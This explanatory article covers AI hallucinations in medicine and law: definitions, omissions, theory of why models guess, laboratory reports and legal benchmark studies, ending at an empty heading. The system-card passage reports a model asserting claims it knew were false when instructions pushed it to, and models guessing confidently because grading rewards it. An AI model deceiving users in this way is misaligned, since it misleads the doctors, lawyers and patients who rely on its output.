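# AI hallucinations in medicine, law and other safety-critical work: how they are found, reported and corrected

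## What a hallucination is and when it becomes a safety problem

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a statement that a system presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the material the system had to work from. The term applies mostly to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Doctors use these models to write up consultations, lawyers use them to find precedents and draft court filings, and police officers and social workers use them to prepare reports. Because other people act on patient records and court papers, a made-up detail in one can do much more harm than a made-up detail in a holiday itinerary.

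### How a language model produces text

A language model learns statistical patterns in which words tend to follow which from a very large amount of text. To answer a question, it calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. No step in this process looks up a fact. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US standards agency, describes false output as a natural result of this design, because predicting likely words often gives accurate text but sometimes does not. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking research, adds that models absorb both true and false statements during training and have no explicit mechanism for telling them apart. A model can therefore write a false sentence as fluently as a true one.

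In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first searches a document collection, such as a database of statutes, and adds the passages it finds to the user's question. The model then writes its answer from both. It still writes by predicting the next word, so the answer can distort a passage or add claims that it doesn't contain. The search may also retrieve the wrong passage.

Most of the evidence on hallucination in professional work concerns three tasks: answering questions, such as a pharmacist's query about a maximum dose; drafting documents, such as legal briefs; and summarising or transcribing a source, as with an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. How someone can check the result depends on the task. They can compare a summary with its source, but they have to check an answer based only on the model's training against outside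 information. A legal brief needs both checks because it makes claims about the law and the client's file.

### False statements and unsupported ones

A wrong drug dose is a factual error regardless of which documents the system was given. *Black Box Warning*, an article on infectious-disease consultation, describes an early example of a factual error from GPT-3.5. The model's treatment plan for a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection of the lining of the brain, recommended starting antiretroviral drugs immediately. A randomised trial had already shown that immediate treatment raises mortality in these patients, but the plan looked sound to a non-specialist.

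An error against a source may sound plausible, so only a comparison with the source exposes it. For example, an AI scribe can record a physical examination in the notes of a telephone consultation. Researchers call this a failure of faithfulness, and an error against the world a failure of factuality. They also distinguish output that contradicts its source ("intrinsic") from output that adds to it ("extrinsic"). *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the first with a summary that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and the second with a summary of an article on Paris that says the city has Europe's largest rainforest. Contradictions are often easier to catch, because a checker can compare the two sentences side by side.

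An unsupported statement, meaning one with no basis in the source the system should have followed, can still be true. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* describes AI summaries of calls between doctors about heart-attack patients. In one summary, the model inferred hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure, from confusion and a history of cirrhosis. The callers had mentioned both signs but never the diagnosis. Raters marked such inferences as hallucinations without reporting them as inaccurate. The summaries also contained false statements, such as listing a drug as given when the caller had only considered it or had it ready. The formal definition of hallucination in *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of the field, also covers correct statements if nothing in the training data supports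 them. Counting such statements as hallucinations seems right for medical records, because readers take an entry to mean that somebody observed or diagnosed what it describes. But it means that a hallucination rate can include true statements.

A fabricated citation refers to a case, statute or paper that does not exist, such as the invented cases that have appeared in court filings. A misrepresented source exists but does not support the claim it is cited for. A database search will usually expose a fabricated citation, but someone has to read a misrepresented source to detect the problem.

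### Why omissions count separately

An omission is an important fact in the source that the output leaves out. Nothing in the output shows that the fact is missing, so a reviewer can find the omission only by going back through the whole source. Hallucination rates are calculated as a share of what the system wrote, while omission rates are calculated as a share of what it should have written. A single combined score would also hide a trade-off, since an AI scribe that writes shorter notes has fewer chances to invent something but more chances to leave something out.

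Omissions may well be more common than hallucinations. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45% in AI-written clinical notes. The ten physicians in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, who gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts, also reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. But one hallucination changed a patient's "moderate" narrowing of the aortic valve to "severe", which could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. Counting omissions also takes more judgement, because every summary leaves something out and a reviewer has to decide what mattered.

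### The quarrel over the word

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience with no external stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that language models have no sensory experience. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for producing false details without meaning to deceive or recognising that they are false. NIST also uses "confabulation", and notes that commenters objected to "hallucination" and "fabrication" because they attribute human characteristics to software. But Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, call both "hallucination" and "confabulation" anthropomorphising.

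A more practical problem is that "confabulation" has conflicting technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2024) uses it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked repeatedly for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses it for errors that persist however the question is phrased, and calls errors that disappear on rephrasing "semantic illusions". The sotorasib mistake would be a confabulation under the first definition but a semantic illusion under the second. "Hallucination" is vaguer, but most readers know roughly what it covers.

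Kim and colleagues also distinguish hallucination from abstention, which is when a system declines to answer or says that it does not know. They argue that a confident error is a hallucination and an abstention is not, because an abstention warns the reader. In their audit of papers from five major conferences, 35% defined hallucination this way. In their small survey of 24 first authors, 23 thought researchers should keep hallucination and uncertainty separate, and four said their own work had done so. A test that scores "I don't know" as an error makes a cautious system look worse than it is.

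Medical writers broaden the term in a different way. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* proposes seven categories of medical hallucination, including harmful recommendations and failure to follow instructions. Hallucination rates from different papers may therefore measure very different things, so it helps to read each paper's definition before its rate.

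### What makes a use safety-critical

Whether a hallucination endangers anyone depends on how severe the harm could be, whether anyone can undo it, how far people rely on the output, and whether anyone can notice the error. Article 7 of the EU's AI Act uses similar criteria. Before adding a new use to the list of high-risk systems, the European Commission must weigh the extent of possible harm, how easily the outcome can be reversed, how dependent people are on it, and whether a human can override it. The article does not count outcomes that damage health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. It applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Under the Act, a system that does not materially influence a decision may fall outside the high-risk class.

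Medicine meets all these conditions. A wrong allergy entry can kill, and correcting the record does not undo a dose already given. Later doctors rely on the note because they were not in the room. The doctor who signs it is the obvious person to notice a mistake, but checks it from memory and often in a hurry. Patients can also catch errors, though many never read their medical letters. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) reports a case in which the patient herself found the invented drug use in one of these letters.

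Hallucinations are more likely to be noticed in legal work, because the opposing lawyer and the judge both have good reason to look up citations. An appeal can reverse some of the damage, but it costs money. This protection is weaker for self-represented litigants (people who conduct a court case without a lawyer), who may lack both the training and the database access to check what a chatbot produced.

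In policing, a report that cites an event that never happened can contribute to a ban or an arrest. The people affected may never see the report, and time spent in custody cannot be undone. Errors in social care can also be serious and hard to detect. A family cannot easily opt out of an assessment that may affect whether a child stays at home. If the summary includes a remark that no one made, the social worker who was present may be the only official able to tell.

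If a character in a computer game invents a piece of local history, the player loses nothing and may enjoy it. *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists games, spam filters and product suggestions among the uses that present no particular risk. The same language model could write both the game's dialogue and a clinical note, so it makes little sense to call a model safe or unsafe without naming the use.

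### Expected harm

These considerations fit into one line:

**expected harm = frequency of the error × chance that it goes unnoticed × severity if it does**

Hospitals have used a version of this, called failure modes and effects analysis, for years. In the method described by IHI's *QI Essentials Toolkit* (2017), a team lists what could go wrong in a process and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for likelihood, for the chance that nobody detects it, and for severity. The team multiplies the scores to get a priority number between 1 and 1,000. In the toolkit's medication example, giving a patient a first dose before the pharmacist has reviewed the order scores 6 × 5 × 1 = 30. Drawing the wrong dose from a multi-dose vial is less likely but far more serious, and scores 4 × 5 × 7 = 140. The scores only rank failures, and nobody has shown that a 10 is ten times as bad as a 1, so the product helps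 a team decide what to fix first but doesn't measure harm. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapts a related method to AI-generated clinical text.

A hypothetical example shows how much the middle term matters. Suppose an AI scribe writes 10,000 notes a month and makes two kinds of error, never both in the same note. Severity is in arbitrary units.

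| Error | Notes affected | Chance it goes unnoticed | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled clinic name | 500 | 1% | 1 | 5 |
| "No known allergies" for a patient who named one | 10 | 60% | 100 | 600 |

The garbled name is fifty times as common as the other error but does less than a hundredth as much harm in total. If the vendor halves the rate of garbled names, the share of notes with an error falls from 5.1% to 2.6%, but expected harm falls only from 605 to 602.5.

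Real data show the same gap between frequency and severity. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 orthodontic questions to five language models. Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained a hallucination, but only 65 (13.0%) contained something that could change a treatment decision. Most of the other hallucinations were citations that the researchers could not verify. The overall rate ranged from 73% to 100% across the models, while the rate of hallucinations that could affect treatment ranged only from 10% to 16%. Comparing the models by overall rate would therefore mainly show differences in their citations. Neither rate describes everyday use, because 45 of the 100 questions contained something fictitious, such as a bracket system that does not exist. These are called false-premise questions, and the system should reject their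 incorrect assumption. Allaf and Ozcan also defined the severity tiers themselves, and the study involved no patients.

The error rate depends on the unit being counted. A claim-level rate is the share of individual statements that contain an error, while answer-level and note-level rates are the shares of whole answers and whole notes that contain one. If 1% of statements are wrong, each note has 50 statements and errors occur independently, about 40% of notes contain at least one error (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Both rates are correct, so a vendor can cite the lower one and a critic the higher one.

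### From detection to monitoring

Dealing with a hallucination starts with detection. A reader may spot it, a database search may fail to find the cited case, or an LLM judge, a language model that checks another model's output, may flag it. The next step is characterisation, which means establishing what kind of error it is, how serious it is, how often it occurs and who has already relied on it. The person who found it then has to report it to somebody able to act, such as the vendor, the employer, a regulator or the court. Near misses, errors that someone caught before they harmed a patient or client, should be reported too because they also reveal weaknesses.

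Correcting the record and preventing further errors are separate tasks that are easy to confuse. The first involves amending the note and telling everyone who received a copy, and the second involves changing the software or withdrawing it. Monitoring then shows whether the fix still works, particularly after the vendor replaces the model. For this purpose, many organisations keep and update a hazard log, which lists the ways a system could cause harm, with the control and the remaining risk for each.

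### Recall, precision and false alarms

Detection needs its own measures because a detector can miss errors or flag correct text. In another invented case, a detector checks 1,000 statements, 20 of which are wrong.

| | Statement is wrong | Statement is sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector flags it** | 16 | 49 |
| **Detector passes it** | 4 | 931 |

Recall is the share of real errors that the detector catches, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound statements that the detector wrongly flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Even with 80% recall and 5% false alarms, about three flags in four waste the reader's time, because sound statements far outnumber errors. If 200 of the 1,000 statements were wrong, the same detector would make 160 correct flags and 40 false ones, and its precision would be 80%.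 Precision measured on a test set full of planted errors will therefore overstate the detector's precision on mostly clean notes.

Published detectors can do badly on either measure. Kim and colleagues tested seven that rely on signs of uncertainty. On average, these missed 50.4% of the confabulations that a model still asserted when it could say "I don't know", so their recall was just under half, though it varied widely between methods. Allaf and Ozcan used an automated rule to flag answers with unsupported numbers, then rated all 53 flagged answers themselves. Nine contained an incorrect value, so the rule's precision in detecting wrong numbers was 17%. Another 36 contained figures that were acceptable but unsourced. Counting those as errors too raises the precision to 85%.

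## Theory: why language models state false things

The way language models write explains why they sometimes make mistakes, but not which facts they get wrong or why they state a guess confidently instead of admitting doubt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical answer to both questions. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-source model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

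One theory attributes false statements to both stages of training. Pretraining, in which a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text, makes some errors statistically unavoidable. Post-training, which turns that model into an assistant, could teach it to express uncertainty, but the usual tests reward guessing.

### From judging to writing

According to the pretraining argument, a model that wrote only valid statements, in the same proportions as its training text, could also be used to tell valid statements from errors, because it would give the valid ones a higher probability. If telling them apart is hard, then writing without errors must be hard too.

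To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible statements into a valid set V and an error set E. The model's error rate is the total probability it gives to statements in E. They assume that the training text contains no errors, and they set a quiz in which half the items come from that text and half are random picks from E. The model's own probabilities supply the answers: a statement counts as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The misclassification rate is the share of quiz items that this rule gets wrong. Then:

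**error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ**

The rule can go wrong by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid statement. Every error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model produces these errors at least as often as they appear among the quiz's errors. If the rule rejects valid statements that make up 10% of the training text, a model that matches the text must also put about 10% of its output below the threshold. The term δ measures how far the model departs from this match. Valid statements below the threshold can make up only a small share of the output, at most |V|/|E|, so the rest of that 10% must be errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half the quiz.

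Both corrections are often small. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If the misclassification rate is 20% and δ is 1%, the model must be wrong at least 38% of the time. For a yes-or-no question, |V|/|E| is 1 or more and the bound is useless. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions with no "I don't know" option.

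The δ term measures miscalibration, the gap between a model's probabilities and real frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70% of those days. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to text that occurs. If δ were large, rescaling some probabilities would reduce the penalty, so training tends to make δ small.

### Facts seen only once

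Judging is hardest when facts follow no pattern, because knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help with the next one. For such facts, Kalai and Vempala had already proved a lower bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), in a setting without questions or the option of saying "I don't know". The 2025 paper adds both. It defines the singleton rate as the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. With at least 99% probability:

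**error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ**

Here N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

Singletons matter because they indicate how much the training data left out, not because the model forgets facts it saw once. This way of estimating what is missing goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the first 100 birds in a survey belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is from a new species is about 20%. Similarly, a high singleton rate means that many questions will concern people who never came up in training. A calibrated model answers these questions about as often as its training text would, and it has to guess the answers.

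Suppose a training set has 100 million examples about birthdays, of which 20 million are singletons. If δ is zero, the corrections subtract about 2 points from the 20% singleton rate, which leaves a floor of 18% on the error rate. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about 20.1% here, so the floor is close to the best possible result. With the same singleton rate, the floor drops to 7.7% for one million examples and disappears for 10,000. The popular summary that a model will get at least 20% wrong if 20% of facts appear once is therefore accurate only for very large datasets.

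### Which professional errors to expect

Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears so often in their training text. By the same reasoning, they should be reliable on the standard treatment for high blood pressure and weaker on a rare metabolic disease that appears in a few case reports. In law, they should handle leading cases better than obscure ones. Page numbers should be especially difficult, because the page a passage appears on can't be worked out from the content of the judgment. But citation formats follow a pattern that models learn easily, so an invented citation can be perfectly formatted.

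Drug doses are only partly arbitrary, since they depend on weight, kidney function and the type of drug. A model can therefore make a reasonable guess from similar drugs, but will probably be wrong when a patient needs an unusual dose. This reasoning goes beyond what Kalai and colleagues proved, because their singleton result assumes that answers are random and independent.

Other errors come from a model that is poorly suited to the task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model reads text as tokens, such as "EEP" and "SEE", which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Reasoning can fix such a miscount but can't supply a fact, such as a birthday, that was never in the training data. Models also do worse on questions unlike those they trained on. *Hallucinations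 in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) adds causes that arise during use, such as ambiguous prompts and randomness in choosing the next token.

### Summaries and searches

The theory explains much less about errors by AI scribes and other tools that summarise a source. The general bound still holds if the source counts as part of the prompt and every unfaithful summary counts as an error. But the singleton result doesn't explain these errors, because the fact the model needs is in the transcript. If the model writes "left knee" when the patient said "right knee", the likely cause is a poor model, and the theory gives no way to estimate how often that happens. It also doesn't distinguish a note with one error from a note with ten, or a minor error from a serious one.

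Retrieval-augmented generation helps language models with rare facts by looking them up. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced hallucination. Their mathematics doesn't model the search, so it can't be used to predict how often a system will fetch a repealed statute or the wrong patient's letter. They argue that when a search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing.

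### Why guessing pays

A model can escape the bound by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program with a database of answers and a calculator, which can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in their sense (δ is large) because it doesn't reproduce the patterns of ordinary text. Post-training can also make a model less calibrated. OpenAI's charts show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and less so afterwards. An assistant could therefore learn to abstain, but assistants still often guess, which needs a separate explanation.

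Kalai and colleagues blame hallucinations on the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can't score worse than "I don't know" and sometimes scores better, so a model tuned to do well on these tests learns to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

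"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, and abstaining scores zero. A model with confidence p then expects p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) points from answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, although the paper misprints it as 2.

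| Confidence in the answer | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | Expected score, t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −0.90 | −8.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 85% | 0.85 | 0.70 | −0.50 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the US SAT once used them. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the threshold in the question and building it into the main benchmarks, since developers can ignore a separate hallucination test. A stated threshold also lets an auditor ask the same questions at several values of t and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises.

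### Objections

The database-and-calculator program shows that hallucination is not inevitable, contrary to what the title of the 2023 paper suggests, but the program is nearly useless. A legal assistant that declined every question about an obscure case would invent no citations, but lawyers would stop using it. Abstaining therefore prevents errors by leaving questions unanswered, and users will tolerate only so many of those. It also works well only if the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. Detectors based on semantic entropy look for similar signs of doubt from outside the model, by measuring how much the meaning of its answers varies when a question is repeated.

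*Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, raises another objection, which is that the 2023 framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if it is true. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by letting the user of the theory decide what counts as an error. It still assumes error-free training text, which no real model has, but Kalai and colleagues reply that flawed text should only raise the error rate.

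The incentive argument has the biggest gap. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong grading, but they don't measure how strongly such grading shapes the models companies release. They also acknowledge that several post-training methods have reduced hallucination.

### What the laboratories report

If grading drives guessing, models should abstain more when developers penalise wrong answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, reports results on a test with such a penalty, AA-Omniscience, which asks questions on 41 topics without web access. The score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the t = 0.5 rule. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, so it got at most 21.5% of the questions wrong (the figure if it never abstained).

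Mythos 5.1 scored about the same as the earlier Mythos 5 on the penalised test, but it abstained less and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. With a penalty of 9, which better suits questions about drug doses, it would have fallen further behind. The newer model guessed more despite the penalty, but this is only weak evidence against the incentive argument, because the card doesn't separate the effect of grading from other changes in training.

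The September card also reports an automated audit of about 4,100 simulated investigations per model, in which Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files, tool outputs and earlier messages significantly less often than previous models. It was therefore more faithful to its sources but made more factual errors from memory, so it makes sense to measure the two separately. On another test, it was more likely than recent Claude models to assert falsehoods, such as that the moon landing was faked, when its instructions pushed it to. It identified these claims as false in its written reasoning, so a lack of knowledge can't explain them.

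Earlier in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview abstained far more often on a different test, which asked factual questions in several languages. It answered "Unsure" to 55.2% of the questions and got 12.1% wrong, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. So 27% of the answers it attempted were wrong, and under the t = 0.9 rule it would have scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question. In July, Anthropic reported a "surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about, as the incentive argument predicts.

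OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports hallucination tests on cases that users flagged, as does *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update on two cheaper models. These tests can show whether a new model handles known problems better, but not how common errors are in ordinary use. They also leave out mistakes that no user noticed.

Aigazine reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025) got 0.8% of its claims wrong and made at least one major error in 5.8% of its answers. An AI grader with web access checked answers to thousands of prompts that resembled real conversations, so the rates include the grader's own mistakes. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post citing press coverage of OpenAI's figures, instead gives an average hallucination rate of 10.9%, and a lower one with web browsing. The older models also rank differently in the two sets of figures.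 GPT-5.1 has a lower rate than GPT-5 in the blog post (12.7% against 16.8%) but a higher one in Aigazine's answer-level figures (8.8% against 7.3%).

The evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra is much weaker. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a Chinese article published within hours of the model's November launch, reports that developers found more hallucinations, but first impressions can't establish a rate. The article also quotes a general capability index that scores Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, but this index doesn't measure the rate of factual errors.

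Google has been less open about hallucination rates than Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish them, according to Werth's *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns*. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated in October 2026. The clearest example of how Google measures factual accuracy is from an older model, Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual answers from memory, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy alone can't show how much of that gain came from better knowledge and how much from declining to answer less often.

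*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a Google benchmark that separates answers based on a supplied document, on memory and on web search. On the memory questions, The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 got 55.8% right and declined 13.3%, so about 64% of its attempted answers were correct. If it had guessed on the questions it declined and got one in five right, its accuracy would have risen to 58.5%, but it would also have given false answers to another 10.6% of the questions.

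## Tests with known answers in law and medicine

If language models guess at rare facts, their errors should be easy to find by asking questions with known answers. Researchers in law and medicine have done this many times, putting such questions to one or more systems and counting the wrong replies. Unlike researchers who study court filings or patient records, they control the questions, so they can vary one thing at a time, such as how famous a case is, and see whether the error rate changes.

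The answers can come from a database that lists, for example, who wrote a court opinion or when a later court overruled it. Where no database has the answer, experts have to write it, which is slower and leaves room for disagreement. Researchers can also ask about something that does not exist, as Allaf and Ozcan did in their orthodontic test, so that any detailed answer is unsupported. Allaf and Ozcan still had to check the citations in the answers against PubMed and CrossRef, two indexes of published research.

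### Questions about American court cases

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four language models about federal court cases in the United States. They drew 5,000 cases at random from each level of the federal courts (district courts, courts of appeals and the Supreme Court) and ran more than 800,000 queries. On questions whose answers could be checked against a database, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Meta's Llama 2 was wrong 88% of the time. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 fell in between. Refusals did not count as errors. Newer models have replaced all four, so the rates are out of date, but the study still shows in detail where legal errors tend to occur.

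One task gave the model a case's name and citation and asked which court had decided it. GPT-4 made no mistakes on Supreme Court cases but named the wrong court for 49% of appeals cases and 83% of district court cases. A citation to the *U.S. Reports* can only be to a Supreme Court case, whereas the series for district courts covers 94 courts. GPT-4 therefore did badly when it had to recall the court instead of inferring it from the citation, as the theory predicts for facts that follow no pattern.

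Error rates also fell sharply for roughly the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases, measured by how other cases cite them, in every model except Llama 2. Errors were most common for the oldest and newest cases. Prominence doesn't explain everything, since the models did worst of all on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential appeals court.

No database lists a case's central holding, the legal rule that later courts take from it. Dahl and colleagues therefore asked the model for each holding twice, with some randomness in its choice of words, and used GPT-4 to look for contradictions between the two replies. GPT-4's own replies contradicted each other for 60 of 100 Supreme Court cases and 83 of 100 appeals cases.

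Dahl and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because a model that makes the same mistake twice passes the test. A contradiction shows that at least one of the two replies is wrong, so a 60% contradiction rate means that at least 30% of the replies are wrong. The real figure was probably much higher. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) compared 300 of the model-written holdings from this dataset with the actual cases and could confirm only 42.

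Dahl and colleagues also tested whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. They measured confidence by asking each question ten more times and calculating the share of replies that agreed with the original answer. All four models were overconfident. GPT-4 made the fewest errors, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 19 percentage points, compared with 10 for GPT-3.5 and 6 for PaLM 2. A rule such as "answer only when confidence is at least 90%" would therefore have worked less well on GPT-4 than on those two models.

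### Legal research products

Companies that sell legal databases responded to the early scandals over invented cases by adding retrieval-augmented generation. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that it avoided the problem by using trusted content. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these claims on three products: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. They publicly registered their 202 questions before the test so that nobody could accuse them of selecting questions the products had got wrong.

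The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source for something the source does not support. They counted it as incomplete if it was a refusal or if it was correct but had no citations. Another grader, who had not seen the original grades, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed on 85%.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of questions, and Westlaw's product on a third. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a database, so retrieval helped, but it came nowhere near eliminating hallucinations. The similar rates for Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI are misleading, because Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI, which searched only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, gave incomplete answers to 62%. If incomplete answers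 are left out, about a fifth of the answers from Lexis+ AI contained a hallucination, compared with nearly half of those from Ask Practical Law AI.

Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's product cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court held. In another answer, it said the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which a state court cannot do. It also attributed a defendant's actions to the court. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on car searches as current law and cited the case that had overturned it. The link led to a real decision, so LexisNexis's claim about its citations was true in a narrow sense.

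Retrieval can also make an error worse. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The search returned a real case with a plaintiff named William Luther, probably because the names were similar, and the model described it as one of Wilgarten's opinions. Westlaw's product sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the text first and then withheld citations to overruled cases, which would remove a lawyer's clearest sign that the rule had been overruled.

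Some of Westlaw's higher rate may come from longer answers, which averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI.

### Invented citations in drafted documents

Lawyers and self-represented litigants also ask chatbots to write whole documents, and this is how most invented cases reach a court. Liu and colleagues wrote 92 prompts asking for documents like those in which judges had found fabricated citations. They gave the prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025, each of which had been the default for free users. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers looked up all of them.

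About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were fabricated. The rate fell to 1.23% with a GPT-4o release from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.001). So newer models don't always invent fewer cases. The experiment doesn't show why the rate rose, and the newest model it tested is a year older than the current ones.

These rates cover only citations to nonexistent cases and citations that pair one case's name with another's reference number. Liu and colleagues identified five kinds of error in real court filings and used them to build a test for citation-checking software.

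| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | A self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". | Search for the case |
| Mismatched name | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with the Westlaw number of *Dolberry v. Jakob*. | Look up the number and compare the names |
| Wrong page | A citation gives page 511 for a passage on page 514 (an example made for the test). | Open the case at that page |
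| Misquotation | A plaintiff in Colorado quoted words from *Chambers v. NASCO* that do not appear in the decision. | Search the full text |
| Misrepresented content | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a point about defamation that the opinion does not make. | Read the opinion |

LexisNexis has a nearly identical list. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a law librarian's article on how databases label such cases, quotes the company's plan to mark each suspect citation as an invented citation, an invented name attached to a real citation, an invented quotation or an invented holding. The list has no category for wrong page numbers.

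Checking can take more work even as error rates fall, because newer models put more citations in each document and somebody has to look up every one. Suppose an older model writes a brief with 10 citations, 5% of which are fabricated, and a newer one writes a brief with 30, of which 2% are. The newer brief takes three times as many searches. It also contains slightly more fabricated citations on average, 0.6 compared with 0.5, and if errors occur independently, the chance of at least one rises from 40% to 45%.

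Each search may also take longer. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, which a lawyer may know by heart. The median case it cited had more than 500 citations by other cases, compared with only 105 for one of the GPT-4o models. An obscure case might suit the client's facts better, but fewer people will notice if the brief gets it wrong. Liu and colleagues also expect cheaper drafting to increase the number of filings. If the person filing doesn't check the citations, the opposing lawyer, the judge and the judge's clerks have to.

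### Counting claims and counting answers

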